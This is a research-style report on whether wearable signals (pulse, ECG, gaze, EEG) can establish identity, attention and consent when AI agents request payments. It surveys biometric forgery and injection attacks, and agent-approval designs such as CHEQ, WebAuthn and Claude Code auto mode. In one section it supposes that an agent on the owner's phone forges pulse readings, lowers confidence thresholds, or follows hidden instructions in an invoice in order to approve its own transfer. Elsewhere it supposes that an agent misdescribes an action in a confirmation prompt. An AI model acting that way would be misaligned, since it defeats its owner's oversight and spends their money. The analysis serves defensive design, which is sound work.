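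How strongly an acceptance indicates that the owner is wearing the watch depends on who else might be wearing it. On average, the system accepts the owner 88.23% of the time and an impostor 0.48% of the time, so an acceptance is about 184 times as likely from the owner, which is strong evidence against a random thief. But for participant 49's watch, the system accepts the owner 79% of the time and participant 43 about 22% of the time, so an acceptance is less than four times as likely from the owner. If relatives' pulses tend to resemble each other, this problem would be worst within the household, where other people can most easily get the watch.

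*Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (2017) examined 16 sets of biometric data and found that errors were very often concentrated in particular people. Eye-movement recognition was especially prone to this, while errors in recognising people by how they use a touchscreen were more evenly spread. Adding a distinctive feature sometimes lowered the average error rate but concentrated the errors further. Pupil size, for example, could separate most people but leave two people with similar pupils permanently hard to tell apart.

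The paper recommends reporting the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if every impostor causes the same number of false acceptances and approaches 1 if a few impostors cause nearly all of them. If one impostor out of ten caused every error, the coefficient would be 0.9. A bank could therefore judge two systems very differently even if they had the same false acceptance rate.

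The same paper reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that 13 had either included the impostors' data in training or picked training samples at random from the whole recording period. In its own experiments, including impostors' data made error rates 63% too low, and random sampling made them 81% too low. A true error rate of 10% would then appear as 3.7% or 1.9%. These figures come from behavioural signals such as eye movements and touch, so they don't provide a correction factor for pulse recognition. But they suggest that Shao and colleagues' main test, which included impostors in training, could be considerably too optimistic.

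### What a majority vote changes

Voting works well against scattered errors. Suppose the system accepts a wearer only when at least three of the last five decisions agree. If errors within each group of five were independent, the expected number of errors per hour would change as follows:

| Error | Each decision counts alone | Three of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts an average impostor | 8.6 | 0.002 |
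| The system rejects the owner | 212 | 24 |
| The system accepts participant 43 as participant 49 | 388 | 127 |

An average impostor would now need about 500 hours to get one false acceptance, but participant 43 would still get through about twice a minute. Voting makes a system more consistent, so it removes only the errors that are rare for a given pair of people. It would help an impostor who passed more than half of the individual decisions.

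Overlapping windows reduce the benefit of voting, because one disturbance can affect several votes. Shao and colleagues' 80% confidence requirement would probably prevent some of participant 43's acceptances, but it would also reject the owner more often. A payment system could also require a match lasting several minutes, or ask for a code after any rejection. Both measures would slow down a thief with an unfamiliar pulse, but they might delay someone with a very similar pulse only briefly. They would also interrupt the owner more often, when the system was supposed to reduce interruptions.

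### The same person the next day

A pulse also changes over time. *Exploring Reliable PPG Authentication on Smartwatches in Daily Scenarios* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested its system on people whose recordings were not used in training, which is closer to how a bank would use it. The study first recorded 28 people doing ten everyday activities. Its basic model had an equal error rate of 6% on readings taken while people were still, and 26% when movement such as walking and jumping was included. With the threshold set to reject the owner 10% of the time, including movement raised the false acceptance rate from 3% to 55%.

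The researchers then added a filter to discard readings that weren't clean enough to use. This lowered the equal error rate to 3.5%, the best result in the study, but only about a quarter of the readings passed. A sensor can therefore record continuously while the system recognises the wearer only occasionally. Tang and colleagues suggest strict filtering for payments. Under that setting, an agent that asked for approval while the wearer was running would have to wait until they stopped.

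Filtering out movement didn't solve the problem of time. In a second experiment, 32 people returned on five consecutive days and sat while the researchers recorded them. One day after enrolment the equal error rate was 26.1%, even though the researchers had adapted the model with other people's recordings from the later days. After three days it was 33.2%, where guessing would give 50%. (The paper gives 5.3% for two days, which is probably a misprint, since another measure of accuracy was slightly worse on that day than the day before.)

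Longer enrolment seems to help. Shao and colleagues had one volunteer record 20 minutes of pulse a day for ten days, then tested the system on 18 waking hours that included driving, climbing stairs and exercising. It identified the volunteer correctly 80.7% of the time. That is much better than the next-day results from Tang and colleagues, although the two studies measured different things and Shao's had only one participant. At that accuracy, the system would still make about 350 wrong decisions an hour before voting.

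A watch could keep up with these changes by retraining itself. Shao and colleagues suggest updating the model overnight from the day's cleanest readings and returning to the old model if confidence drops. This needs separate evidence of who wore the watch that day. If participant 43 had borrowed participant 49's watch, the system might learn from the wrong person's pulse and accept participant 43 more readily afterwards.

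Replacing the watch causes a similar problem. Shao and colleagues found that a model trained on one watch doesn't work well on another, even one of the same type. They regard this as acceptable because the aim is to link one person to one device. But a customer who loses the watch must enrol again, and the bank can't use the old pulse model to check that the right person is enrolling.

### Forging a heartbeat

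The clearest demonstration of forgery is nearly ten years old and involved ECG. The Nymi Band was a wristband that recognised its wearer's heartbeat when they touched an electrode with the other hand. Mastercard was testing it for contactless payments, and Nymi stated in its technical description that nobody knew how to falsify an ECG and present it to a recognition system.

Eberz, Patané and colleagues (2017) tested that claim in *Broken Hearted*. They recorded 41 people in all, using medical monitors, a smartphone monitor and the band. They used one group's recordings to learn how the shape of a heartbeat differs between devices. They then enrolled 21 other people on the band and played each person's recordings into its electrodes, using equipment as ordinary as an audio player.

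With recordings made on the band itself, the attack succeeded against 17 of the 21 people (81%). Two of the other four couldn't unlock the band themselves either, so poor enrolment may explain those two failures. With unaltered recordings from other devices, the attack succeeded against 9 people (43%). Adjusting those recordings to resemble the band's own raised the number to 13 (62%).

These figures are success rates per victim, and some cases allowed several tries. The band didn't limit the number of attempts. A real attacker would also have needed the victim's band and the phone paired with it. Newer products might resist this particular attack. But the experiment showed that a system can match the right heartbeat when the person isn't there, and that its low false acceptance rate against strangers doesn't measure this risk.

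An attacker can also imitate a victim's ECG without replaying a recording. *On the vulnerability of ECG verification to online presentation* (2017) describes a way to transform any ECG so that it closely resembles the victim's. With time to prepare, the method had an average success rate of 97.43% against systems that analyse the whole waveform and 94.17% against systems that measure landmarks such as its peaks. When the method worked in real time, the rate fell to about 92% against whole-waveform systems and hardly changed against landmark systems.

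An attacker could, in principle, use their own live heartbeat to forge the owner's signal. Natural variation from beat to beat would then be poor evidence that the signal was genuine, since it would come from a real heart. The system could correctly detect a living person but mistake the attacker for the owner, so passing both a liveness check and an identity check doesn't establish that the owner is alive and present.

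### Pulses from video

An optical pulse reading is harder to imitate at the sensor than an ECG. Shao and colleagues argue that a forger would probably need an artificial arm that reproduces the victim's blood flow under several colours of light, which they consider "far beyond current commodity threat models". They still propose three defences. The watch could vary its lights unpredictably, so that an old recording wouldn't match the current pattern. It could check that the pulse coincides with the tiny wrist movements each heartbeat causes. It could also learn the fine shape of the owner's pulse and flag anything unusual. They didn't test these defences or attempt a forgery.

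Obtaining someone's pulse signal may be easier than faking it at a wrist sensor. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, and therefore the skin's colour, which a camera can detect. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026), a paper about authenticating people across wearable devices, cites many methods for recovering a pulse from video of a face, including one that needs only ambient light. So a video call might expose a signal that an agent's designers treated as private.

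Such a video would not necessarily unlock a watch. A heart rate is much easier to recover than the detailed shape of the pulse wave, and the pulse signal from a face differs from the signal at the wrist. A forger would have to convert one to the other, as Eberz, Patané and colleagues did for ECG devices. Systems that check only for a plausible heart rate would be more vulnerable, because many people share the same heart rate.

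### A heartbeat cannot be reissued

*Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can revoke a physiological biometric once it is compromised. If a password leaks, the bank can cancel it and the customer can choose another, but a customer can't replace their heart signal in the same way.

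A company can make a stolen copy of a scrambled pattern useless by replacing the stored pattern, for example by scrambling the owner's measurements with a new key, as BIND could do for faces. This doesn't help if the thief has the original recording and can play it into the sensor, because the system will scramble the forged reading like a real one.

Leaked health data is therefore also a security problem. Hospitals, fitness apps and research databases collect heart signals for reasons unrelated to payments, and the people who protect those records may not think of them as login credentials. The attacks on the Nymi Band, which succeeded 62% of the time, used this kind of data, recorded on other devices. Eberz and colleagues concluded that keeping ECG data secret isn't a workable defence, because too many devices record it. *When Your Fitness Tracker Betrays You* (2018), a later paper by Eberz,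 Lovisotto and colleagues, studied how far measurements from one setting can be used to predict a person's biometric features in another.

Because a person's pulse changes from day to day, a stolen recording would gradually stop matching. The system has to accept some change to keep recognizing its owner, though, and the more it accepts, the longer the recording remains useful. Frequent retraining would shorten that time if the watch could verify that the new data came from the owner.

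### Replacing the data after the sensor

An attacker who can change the reading after the sensor has taken it doesn't need an artificial arm. Security researchers call this an injection attack. An example is feeding a phone's software a prepared video as if it came from the camera. In a presentation attack, the attacker instead puts a fake in front of the sensor, such as a photograph held up to the phone's camera.

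*Virtual camera detection* (2025) deals with injection attacks on remote identity checks. A virtual camera is a program that other software treats as a camera. It has legitimate uses, such as adding backgrounds to video calls, but it can also feed prerecorded or computer-generated video to an identity check. This matters for the face samples in BIND, vendors' repeated face checks, and any service that reads a pulse from the user's face. The paper cites a method that uses the pulse to expose face forgeries. Unlike a mask, a good enough video of a living person shows a pulse, so an injected recording could contain the sign of life the system checks for.

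The Nymi experiment also included a form of injection. To test different forgeries quickly, the researchers wrote an app that sent stored heartbeats straight to Nymi's matching software, which processed hundreds a minute with no band present. The software could not distinguish a stored heartbeat from a live one.

Shao and colleagues' prototype sends raw pulse readings from the watch over Bluetooth to a laptop, which identifies the wearer. The researchers describe the laptop as trusted, which is reasonable in a laboratory, but on a customer's computer, malware might replace the readings before the recognition software receives them. The proposed movement check might not catch this, since the malware could replace the movement data too. The varying light pattern would catch an old recording, but it could fail if the malware learned the pattern and had time to construct a matching pulse before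 passing the data on.

### What a signed reading would fix

A stronger design gives the sensor its own secret key, held in tamper-resistant hardware. The sensor signs each reading together with the time and a fresh random number from the bank. The bank checks the signature with the public key it has on record for that sensor. Any change to the reading after signing makes the signature invalid, and an old reading contains the wrong random number. LICET's upper trust levels move toward this design, although its draft names no consumer device at the highest level.

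The signature shows which sensor produced the data and that nobody has altered the data since, but it can't show that the sensor was measuring what it was supposed to measure.

| Problem | Would the bank notice from the signature? |
|---|---|
| Malware changes a reading on the phone | Yes |
| Someone sends an old signed reading | Yes, if the signature covers the bank's random number |
| Someone plays a forged heartbeat into the sensor | No, because the sensor signs what it receives |
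| A stranger's pulse resembles the owner's | No |
| The matching software reports the wrong result | No, unless the bank repeats the match or the software runs in hardware it can check |
| An attacker extracts the sensor's key | No |

The attack on the Nymi Band would have produced a valid signature, since the forged heartbeat entered through the electrodes. Stopping it requires a better sensor, such as one that compares electrical and optical signals, though an attacker might learn to imitate both. Eberz, Patané and colleagues expect an arms race like the one over fingerprint readers, where designers add new checks for signs of life and attackers find ways to fake them.

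Signing the sensor data would still be a considerable improvement. An attacker would have to get physical access to a particular sensor or extract its key, and could no longer send false data from anywhere. For many banks, that might matter more than further reducing chance errors. But the protection comes from a key and a device in the customer's possession, so it would be just as strong if the signed message recorded a button press.

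### An agent that could approve itself

Designers of wearables usually assume that a thief is an outsider. But an AI agent that needs the owner's permission may already be running on the owner's phone or computer, with access to much of the owner's data.

Suppose the household agent also manages the wearer's exercise plan and can write to the phone's health records. If the payment service reads the pulse from those records, the agent could add yesterday's readings under today's date and approve its own transfer to the builder without anyone touching the wristband. It might do so because of a programming error, or because a fraudster had hidden instructions in an invoice that the agent read.

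Besides supplying false readings, an agent with full control of the laptop in Shao and colleagues' set-up could replace the stored model of the owner's pulse, lower the 80% confidence requirement, or change the final answer from "unknown" to the owner's name. Encrypting the Bluetooth connection would not prevent any of this, because the laptop has to decrypt the readings before it can use them.

A party that the agent doesn't control, such as the bank or a separate secure chip, should therefore make the decision. That party needs signed readings directly from the sensor, its own copy of the owner's pattern and a threshold that the agent can't change. It should also limit the number of attempts, because an agent that could repeat a rejected request every two seconds would have the same 1,800 chances an hour as the thief.

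Moving the decision to the bank would give it pulse data that can reveal information about a customer's health, and one break-in could expose every customer's pulse data. A secure chip in the wristband could instead do the matching and send only a signed result. This protects the data better but requires the bank to trust the manufacturer's matching software. In either arrangement, the agent should receive only the result of the match.

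### Heart rate in European payment rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works on common rules for banks, has accepted that a heartbeat could help identify a payer. For most electronic payments, the second Payment Services Directive requires independent factors from at least two of three categories: something the customer knows, something the customer has and something the customer is. In a June 2019 opinion on customer authentication under the directive, the EBA listed heart rate as an example of the third category when it identifies the customer, for instance through a wearable.

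The opinion doesn't approve any particular wristband. The technical standards under the directive require a very low probability that a device will authenticate the wrong person, and a bank would have to show that its system meets that requirement. This would be difficult with a wrist pulse, given the next-day error rates that Tang and colleagues measured. The bank would also need to combine heart rate with a password, a registered phone or another factor from a different category.

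The opinion belongs to a set of rules that the EU is replacing. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which will need its own technical standards. Under the 2019 opinion, heart rate counts only towards identifying the customer. For remote payments such as the transfer to the builder, the directive's technical standards separately require that the payer be aware of the amount and the recipient, and a matching heartbeat is not evidence that the payer knows either.

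## Whether the person knows that an approval is being sought

An account holder can approve an agent's payment of 4,000 euros to a builder only if they have understood the request. A pulse is direct evidence that a living body is near the sensor, but not that the person is awake, is paying attention to the device, or has understood the request.

Many wearables already estimate when their wearers are asleep, but blocking approvals at those times would help only a little. Suppose the wearer spends ten minutes a day dealing with the agent's requests and sleeps for eight hours, and the agent takes its reading at a random moment. The chance that the wearer is then thinking about a request is 10 in 1,440, or 0.7%. Ruling out sleep raises it only to 10 in 960, or about 1%, because the wearer is awake for about two-thirds of the time that they know nothing about a request.

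### Payments from sleeping owners' phones

The clearest real cases involve sleeping owners, because they could not have known that an approval was being sought. TechNode (2019) summarises one from China, in which two men used their sleeping roommate's face to unlock his phone and transferred more than 12,000 yuan (about $1,800) through the payment app WeChat. Police charged both with theft. The phone was cheap, at about 1,000 yuan, and its face recognition evidently accepted a man who was asleep.

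A phone can try to prevent this by checking that the owner's eyes are open. That check would not have helped in a later case, reported in Global Times' *Man sentenced to 3.5 years in prison after transferring $23,500* (2021). A man with gambling debts visited his ill ex-girlfriend, cooked for her and prepared her medicine. After she fell asleep, he unlocked her phone with her finger, pulled up her eyelids to pass a face check, and transferred about 150,000 yuan. She learned of the transfer when she checked her phone after waking. A court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and fined him 20,000 yuan.

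In both cases the phone correctly identified the owner and detected that the owner was alive. A lower false acceptance rate or a better test for masks and photographs would not have helped, because the mistake was treating a correct match as the owner's approval. In the second case the thief also produced the outward sign of attention by hand.

These thefts count against the view that requiring a deliberate act solves the problem, because a thief who can lift an eyelid can also press a button. A secret code would have been a better obstacle. But each thief had to be in the room, holding the phone. If an agent accepts a continuous pulse as approval, nobody has to be there. An agent that has misread an invoice could pay it while the wearer sleeps alone, and LICET has no step that would wake them, because it never shows the wearer the action.

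### When looking counts as choosing

Eye tracking seems to offer better evidence of attention than a pulse, since people generally look at what they are thinking about. But people also move their eyes all the time in order to see, which created a basic difficulty for researchers who tried to control computers by gaze. If the computer treats each look as a command, people can't look anywhere without setting something off. In *What You Look At Is What You Get* (1990), Robert Jacob of the US Naval Research Laboratory called this the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold, including his food.

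One remedy is dwell time, which counts a look only if it rests on an object for long enough. Jacob found that 150 to 250 milliseconds worked very well when a wrong choice did no harm, such as when looking at an item brought up information that a look at another item would replace. He found no case in which a dwell of more than about three-quarters of a second was useful by itself, even for choices that are harder to undo. People don't naturally stare at one spot for that long, and the delay made them suspect that the system had crashed. Blinking on purpose was also unattractive, because users had to think about when they blinked. For consequential choices, he favoured looking at the object and pressing a button.

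Treating a steady gaze as approval is a bigger problem for payment requests because the wearer has to look at the request to read it. Reading the payee's name, the account number and the amount may take several seconds. If the required gaze is short, the system would approve the transfer before the wearer finished reading. If it is long, the system might still mistake confusion for consent, because a wearer puzzled by the account number may stare the longest.

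A designer can separate reading from choosing by putting an "approve" box away from the text and counting only a sustained look at the box. The wearer can then read without approving, and can refuse by looking elsewhere. This makes gaze a deliberate act, but the wearer has to stop and answer, which removes the appeal of passive gaze.

### Attentive but mistaken

Someone can study a request closely and still misunderstand it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether sensors could detect this. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. A Garmin watch measured each participant's heart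 and breathing, and smart glasses tracked their gaze.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. None of the watch's measures reliably differed between tasks where they fixed the defect and tasks where they didn't. Signs of arousal fell gradually over the session, which the researchers attribute to people settling in. A system that treated calm as approval would therefore, without good reason, have counted later decisions as more strongly approved.

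Gaze did not consistently distinguish tasks where the person fixed the defect from tasks where they missed it. Across all participants, the eyes paused less often and made smaller jumps when the person fixed the defect. But 16 people fixed one defect and missed another, and when the researchers compared each of these people's own tasks, the difference in jump size was no longer reliable and the difference in pauses reversed.

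The participants who missed defects did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks. They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect. The clearest difference was time. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but the gap partly reflects success, because finding and repairing a defect takes time.

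Averages over a whole task may hide brief reactions, and Dissanayake and colleagues think models fitted to each person might work better. The task was also checking code, which is harder than reading a payment request. Still, the study directly tested a consumer watch on people supervising an agent, and the readings were no use for telling whether those people had understood what the agent had done.

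### Designs that wait for a deliberate act

Most working systems ask a question and wait for the person to do something, rather than trying to infer awareness. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, distinguishes two things such an act can establish. *User presence* means that someone, not necessarily the user, interacted with the authenticator (the phone, computer or security key that holds the user's secret key), usually by touching it. *User verification* means that the authenticator also checked the person's identity with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The authenticator records each result as a single bit and signs both, together with a random challenge from the website.

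Neither bit records what the person saw. The standard treats the touch as consent to a "ceremony", such as logging in, and the website decides what to display during it. For purchases, a related web standard called Secure Payment Confirmation has the browser itself display the payee and the amount, and the signed data includes both.

Software that has taken over a phone might try to fake a user's act of approval. Apple guards against this with a feature it calls secure intent, which physically connects a button to the Secure Enclave, a security processor isolated from the rest of the device's main chip. Even software with full control of the operating system can't imitate the button press. To pay with Apple Pay on an iPhone with Face ID, a customer double-presses the side button and the phone checks their face.

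A wristband can combine a continuous signal with a deliberate act, as the Apple Watch does. After the wearer enters a passcode, the watch stays unlocked for as long as its sensors detect that it is on the wrist. An ordinary Apple Pay purchase still requires a double press. Continuous contact saves the wearer from retyping the code, but Apple doesn't treat it as a decision to buy anything.

Under European payment law, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. When a remote electronic payment needs full customer authentication, the authentication code must also be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. This is called dynamic linking. If the wearer approves a payment of 4,000 euros to the builder, the agent can't use that approval to send 4,500 euros or to pay someone else.

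In November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet for its shopping agents, available at first only to some US subscribers, that requires a security check for every purchase. Pogorelec (2026) describes the steps in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Before the agent can buy anything, the customer sees the contents of the order, the price and the card to be charged, and approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or something comparable. Only then does the card network create a stand-in card number for the agent, so the real number stays hidden from both the agent and the shop.

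The face match identifies the customer, and the review beforehand shows them what they are approving. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that each approval also creates a record of what the customer allowed the agent to buy. OpenAI expects customers eventually to set limits and leave the purchases to the agent. Customers would then no longer review each purchase, so the limits would have to serve as the evidence of approval.

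### One touch for one code change

Tempo, a company that runs a blockchain for payments, built a stricter system for its own programmers. Da Silva (2026), in *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows*, explains that an AI agent or malware on a laptop may hold a programmer's login credentials, so a valid login doesn't show that the programmer wanted a particular change. Tempo's system, which it named Voight-Kampff after the test for artificial humans in *Blade Runner*, therefore asks for a fingerprint each time a reviewer approves a code change:

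1. The reviewer approves the change on GitHub, the website where programmers store and review code.
2. GitHub notifies Tempo's server, which checks that the review applies to the latest version of the change.
3. The server sends a request to the reviewer's Mac.
4. The Mac displays a prompt with the repository, the proposed change and the exact version.
5. The reviewer checks that this is the change they have just reviewed and touches the fingerprint sensor.
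6. The Mac signs the answer with a key that can't leave its Secure Enclave.
7. The server verifies the signature and unblocks the change.

Each request expires quickly, and the server allows only one live request per person, so a reviewer can't confuse two prompts. The key stops working if anyone changes the fingerprints enrolled on the Mac. If an agent used stolen credentials to approve a change on GitHub, the real reviewer would get a prompt about a review they hadn't written, and would have good reason to refuse.

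The signature covers less than the prompt shows. In da Silva's example, the signed message contains the request number, the decision, a key identifier and the time, but not the code change. An auditor has to look up the request number in Tempo's records to see what the request was. This may be good enough inside one company, but for a dispute between a customer and a bank, signing the details of the action itself would be safer.

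### Who writes the prompt

A prompt helps only if it describes the action accurately, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably describe the action wrongly too. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), an Internet-Draft that has since expired, gives the example of a traveller who debates business class and economy with an agent at length and then tells it to go ahead and book. The agent wrongly books business class. If the same agent wrote the confirmation message, it might say only that the agent was about to book the flight they had discussed.

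CHEQ takes the language model out of this step. When the agent tries to book, the airline holds the request and returns the address of a confirmation server. The traveller's browser goes to that server, which fetches a signed description of the booking directly from the airline, with the flight number, date and price. The traveller accepts or rejects the booking, the server passes the answer to the airline, and the agent receives only the result.

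*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a July draft, focuses on what the person signs. The signature covers a hash of the exact action, a random number that makes the signature usable only once, and an expiry time. The draft's example gives the approver fifteen minutes. When signing, the approver must see a faithful, readable version of the action, not just the hash. The agent can attach a reason for asking, such as that the action is irreversible or the payee is new, but the draft treats that reason as a claim by the agent.

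For the builder's payment, a design like this would show the wearer the true account number and amount, which would expose an account number the agent had mistyped. But if a fraudster had already persuaded the wearer that the builder had changed banks, the screen wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the details would match the ones the wearer expected.

### People who tap without reading

Defenders of passive signals reasonably reply that people approve things without reading them. If the tap is a reflex, it may be no better evidence of awareness than a heartbeat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve too many actions stop paying close attention to them.

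Recent figures support the complaint. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

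The testers worked in a specially built environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files or money. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. But the result is consistent with customers' behaviour, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission prompts switched off.

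The same thing seems to happen over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who had each done so repeatedly. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Better code from the agents could explain part of this, but the paper finds that the change followed the reviewer's experience rather than the date. Approval rates for human-written code fell in the same projects.

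Some prompts don't give even a careful reader enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Users shown these prompts were looking at the screen and pressed the button deliberately, but couldn't have known what they were approving.

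Designers also can't safely treat a long run of approvals as a sign of growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. An agent that learned to stop asking because of such approvals would be relying on the decisions its user had thought about least.

### What a careless tap is worth

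A tap is informative only to the extent that people approve actions they want more often than actions they don't. The best evidence from outside software comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, each described in plain language. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others (96 of 238).

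The table compares these figures with Anthropic's. Anthropic gives no approval rate for harmless commands in its experiment, so the table uses the 97% from its customers instead. The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of approval for a wanted action divided by the probability for an unwanted one. If the ratio is 1, an observer can't learn anything from a tap about whether the action was wanted.

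| Who answered | Approved wanted actions | Approved unwanted actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 97% | 86.4% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 97% | About 95% | 1.02 |

Suppose a bank thinks there is a 90% chance that the wearer wants the builder paid. A tap of the kind Yan measured raises that to about 95.5%, but a tap from someone worn down by 50 prompts raises it only to 90.2%. The critics are right that the second kind of tap shows very little about whether the person understood the request, though it does show that someone was probably awake at the screen.

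Yan's participants evidently did not just tap without reading, or they would have approved every action at about the same rate. Instead, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some may have sincerely welcomed an action that went beyond the task, and Yan recognises this by treating what the task authorises and what the person prefers as separate questions. If so, the true ratio is higher than 2.3.

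Asking for a tap also gives the user a chance to refuse, which reading a pulse does not. In Yan's study, people refused 59.7% of the actions that went beyond the task and 5.9% of the necessary ones. Even a user who approves nearly everything can stop the occasional bad payment. If the wearer does nothing, a system that waits for a tap won't send the money, but one that accepts a calm pulse as consent may.

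Approval by tap is also easier to improve than approval by heartbeat. A designer can ask about the whole plan, describe effects instead of commands, and save prompts for actions that matter, but can't make a heartbeat respond to the payee's name. The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans may be more open to disagreement than single commands, but the 39% rejection rate shows that people don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them.

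Asking people to approve every action is an impractical alternative. Yan's participants averaged 142 seconds for 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, the thousand approvals that Visa's Jack Forestell asked people to imagine would take more than two hours. Fewer prompts don't guarantee more care. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

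The strongest alternative to approval by a tired human is a second program that examines the action. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. That is a strong reason to rely less on prompts for catching commands that almost anyone would refuse. It doesn't support reading the user's pulse, because the check examines the command. Such a check also couldn't determine whether the wearer wants to pay the builder, since the payment may look like an ordinary transfer to a known tradesman. If the wearer has decided to withhold the money until the work is finished and hasn't told the agent, the software would have to ask to find out.

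## Whether brain and muscle signals show what a person intends

A wearer may read and understand a payment request and still not want the agent to make the payment. Researchers have tried to detect something like this preference from brain activity, but they use words such as "agreement", "satisfaction" and "intention" for quite different states. The table separates five of these states, using the agent's proposed payment of 4,000 euros to the builder as an example.

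| State | Example | Signal that comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting | The wearer assumes the agent will pay, because it pays every invoice | Error-related potentials, which respond to broken expectations |
| Liking | The wearer is pleased with the new kitchen | EEG patterns that accompany satisfaction |
| Wanting | The wearer would be glad for the builder to have the money | No direct signal; designers infer it from liking or from a lack of surprise |
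| Intending | The wearer has decided to pay on Friday | Brain activity before a movement, but only for the movement itself |
| Approving another's act | The wearer tells the agent to go ahead | A deliberate answer, such as a gesture |

A person can easily have one of these states without the others. A wearer may like the work so far and fully expect the agent to pay, but want to withhold the money because the job is only half done. Someone else may resent a bill and still want to pay it on time.

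### How a decoder finds an error signal

When a person perceives a mistake, their own or a machine's, their brain involuntarily produces an error-related potential, which appears in the EEG within a fraction of a second. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed more than a decade of research and found consistent evidence that a computer can detect this response from a single occurrence.

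A decoder first has to learn what the signal looks like in a particular person. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, published in January 2026, used a typical procedure:

1. The participant watches a cursor jump around a 4×4 grid with a marked target, and silently judges each jump "acceptable" or "not acceptable".
2. Software takes the EEG from 200 to 650 milliseconds after each jump and averages it in nine steps of 50 milliseconds.
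3. It labels a jump correct if the cursor moved within 45 degrees of the direction of the target, and incorrect if it was more than 90 degrees off.
4. A statistical method finds the weighted sum of the averages that best separates the two groups.
5. For a new jump, the software computes the same sum and checks which side of zero it falls on.

In step 3, the software labels each jump by its direction relative to the target, so it would label a jump away from the target "incorrect" even if the participant approved of it. Earlier work with this grid also found that the brain's response grew in proportion to how far a jump violated expectations. The decoder therefore learns to recognise a move that doesn't fit the goal the experimenter set, and the researchers call the result "agreement".

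Step 2 requires the exact moment of the event. That is easy to get for a cursor, but people may notice other mistakes late. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), 12 people watched movements and pressed a button when one was incorrect. The study timed those trials from the button press because the moment of noticing depends on the observer's thinking as well as on the event. An agent with such a button wouldn't need the EEG, since the press would already show that the wearer objected.

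### Agreement about soup

The January study then tested whether its decoder would work in conversation with an AI. Only two people took part in this half of the study. After nine minutes of calibration on the grid, the decoder was correct for 67.4% of one person's jumps and 64.1% of the other's. Guessing would rarely have exceeded 56.2%, so the decoder did better than chance.

Each participant then spent about 35 minutes with an AI that presented pictures and read out 60 sentences. The last word of each sentence fitted well, moderately or badly. For example, "mold" fitted badly in "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold." Participants rated how expected the last word was and gave the word they had expected. These ratings measure surprise, which can occur without disagreement, as with the mould in the soup. A user may also object to a payment that doesn't surprise them.

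In the end the researchers didn't evaluate the decoder statistically in conversation. When it ran continuously, making 50 predictions a second, its output fluctuated constantly instead of responding to particular words, even on the grid recordings it was trained on. The researchers suggest that continuous use would need some other way to identify the moments that matter. They add that judging whether a cursor moves towards a target may be too different from judging whether a word fits. An agent could identify the moment by recording when it displays a request, but each request would interrupt the wearer.

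Continuous detection can work when the mistake is abrupt and the person is absorbed in the task. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had 15 people steer a robotic arm with their right hand and made the arm stop unexpectedly in 30% of trials. Their decoder detected 70% of these errors and raised no false alarm in 86.8% of cases without an error. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* notes that the same group later got continuous detection to work in people with spinal cord injuries.

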